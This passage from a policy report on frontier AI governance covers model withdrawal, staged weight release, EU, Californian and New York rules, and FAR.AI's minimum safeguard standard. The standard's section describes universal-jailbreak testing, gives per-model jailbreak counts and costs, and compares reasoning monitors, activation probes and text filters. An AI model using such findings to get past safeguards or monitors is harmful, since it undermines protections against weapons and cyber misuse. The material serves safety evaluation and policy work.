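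*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that some US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure regained Mythos 5 first, and that Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic on the model. No order could have recalled the models if Anthropic had published their weights. But customers who depended on them lost access without warning, which is one reason a business or a foreign government might prefer a model it can run itself.

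A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can release the model in stages, though this protects the public only if the developer is willing to stop. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way, citing the danger of misuse. According to a framework by Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework, which does not include the results that persuaded the company to go ahead.

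Letting approved users download the weights may be only a temporary compromise between vetted access and open release, because one public leak would make the model in effect open-weight. If 50 organisations each had a 1% chance per year of leaking the weights, and the risks were independent, there would be about a 39% chance of at least one leak within a year. This option makes more sense for a handful of auditors than for hundreds of customers.

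Osprey's developer can set conditions now for publishing the weights later. It might wait until a stripped Osprey does no better than models that people can already download, and until defenders have had six months to use Osprey. It could also train a successor on filtered data and test a stripped copy of the successor. Writing the conditions down early makes it harder to relax them when a competitor releases a model.

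### What the rules require

Current rules on advanced models mostly require developers to assess risks and publish or report what they find. None of the rules discussed here requires a text filter, a probe, steering or a circuit breaker.

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, whether developers host them or publish the weights. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and other attacks.

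The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some of the documentation duties, but not from those on copyright and training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The provider of an open-weight model as dangerous as Osprey would therefore have much the same duties as the provider of a hosted one.

The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute is

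*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of weights used for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. If Wren's developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, *C* is about 7 × 10²³. This is above the 10²³ operations that the European Commission uses as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose, but well below the threshold for systemic risk. If Osprey's developer used 40 trillion tokens, *C* is about 5 × 10²⁵, and the stricter duties apply.

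Compute is only a rough guide to danger. Gomes points out that removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute, so it may not count as a significant modification that would make the person who does it responsible as a provider. Tse and colleagues describe the rule more broadly, as covering changes that significantly affect a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. On that reading, removing the safeguards from a model like Osprey might count. Even so, the rule would do little about someone who published the modified copy anonymously.

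The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues report that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are difficult to monitor after release. It encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and telling users about the risks.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that SB 53 requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

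A developer can meet several of these requirements with one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers both the Californian law and the EU's rules on systemic risk. These frameworks describe the safeguards a company has chosen, so they can help a customer compare developers. However, two companies could publish equally detailed frameworks and protect their models very differently.

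Incident reporting works better for hosted models than for open-weight ones. A host can find an incident in its own logs, while the developer of an open-weight model may hear about one only if a victim or a journalist traces it back to the model. A short reporting deadline makes little difference to incidents that the developer never discovers.

The US government's interventions have also mainly affected hosted models. It imposed the June export controls and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* describes the combined result as a de facto licensing scheme. In August 2026, MacCarthy wrote in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government's voluntary safety reviews apparently excluded open-weight models. If so, the reviews left out the models that most need a check before release.

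Tse and colleagues' November 2026 framework is voluntary and does not prescribe a particular safeguard. It describes filtering dangerous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences. It also recommends that downstream companies, such as hosts and websites that distribute models, take on some of the checks that the original developer can no longer make.

### FAR.AI's minimum standard

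FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards instead specifies attacks that a model should withstand (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A model fails the standard if a known or easily discovered combination of common jailbreaks can reliably get harmful help from it.

To test this, the researchers built 1,000 attacks at random from a collection of known techniques and had an experienced red-teamer design another 500. They ran every attack on a small set of harmful requests, then tested the successful ones on larger sets. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of 72 requests in one subject.

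| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one subject, while none were for the two strongest models. Chance or automatic grading errors are very unlikely to explain differences that large, although the graders missed about 24% of the successful answers in a sample that people checked.

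The test can miss universal jailbreaks that exist. If none of 1,000 random attacks is a universal jailbreak, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%. The researchers estimate that their techniques allow over 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 could work. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and these attacks have often been the most effective. Timm and colleagues therefore present the standard as a minimum and stress that passing it does not make a model secure.

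Developers can choose how to meet the standard. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including monitors that read the model's written reasoning, probes on its activations, and text filters on prompts and responses. They suggest probes can be harder to evade than text filters. But they tested each service as a whole, so their results can't show which layer stopped an attack or whether the strongest models would have passed without one of them.

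Governments could require the AI services they buy to meet the standard, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes. A common test would help buyers, who currently have little basis for judging safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them between models.

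The test is much less informative about open-weight models, because it measures only how a model responds to prompts. Osprey might pass while its developer hosts it, but a copy with the safeguards stripped out would fail the same test on the day the weights were released. A buyer who plans to download a model also needs the results for the stripped copy.
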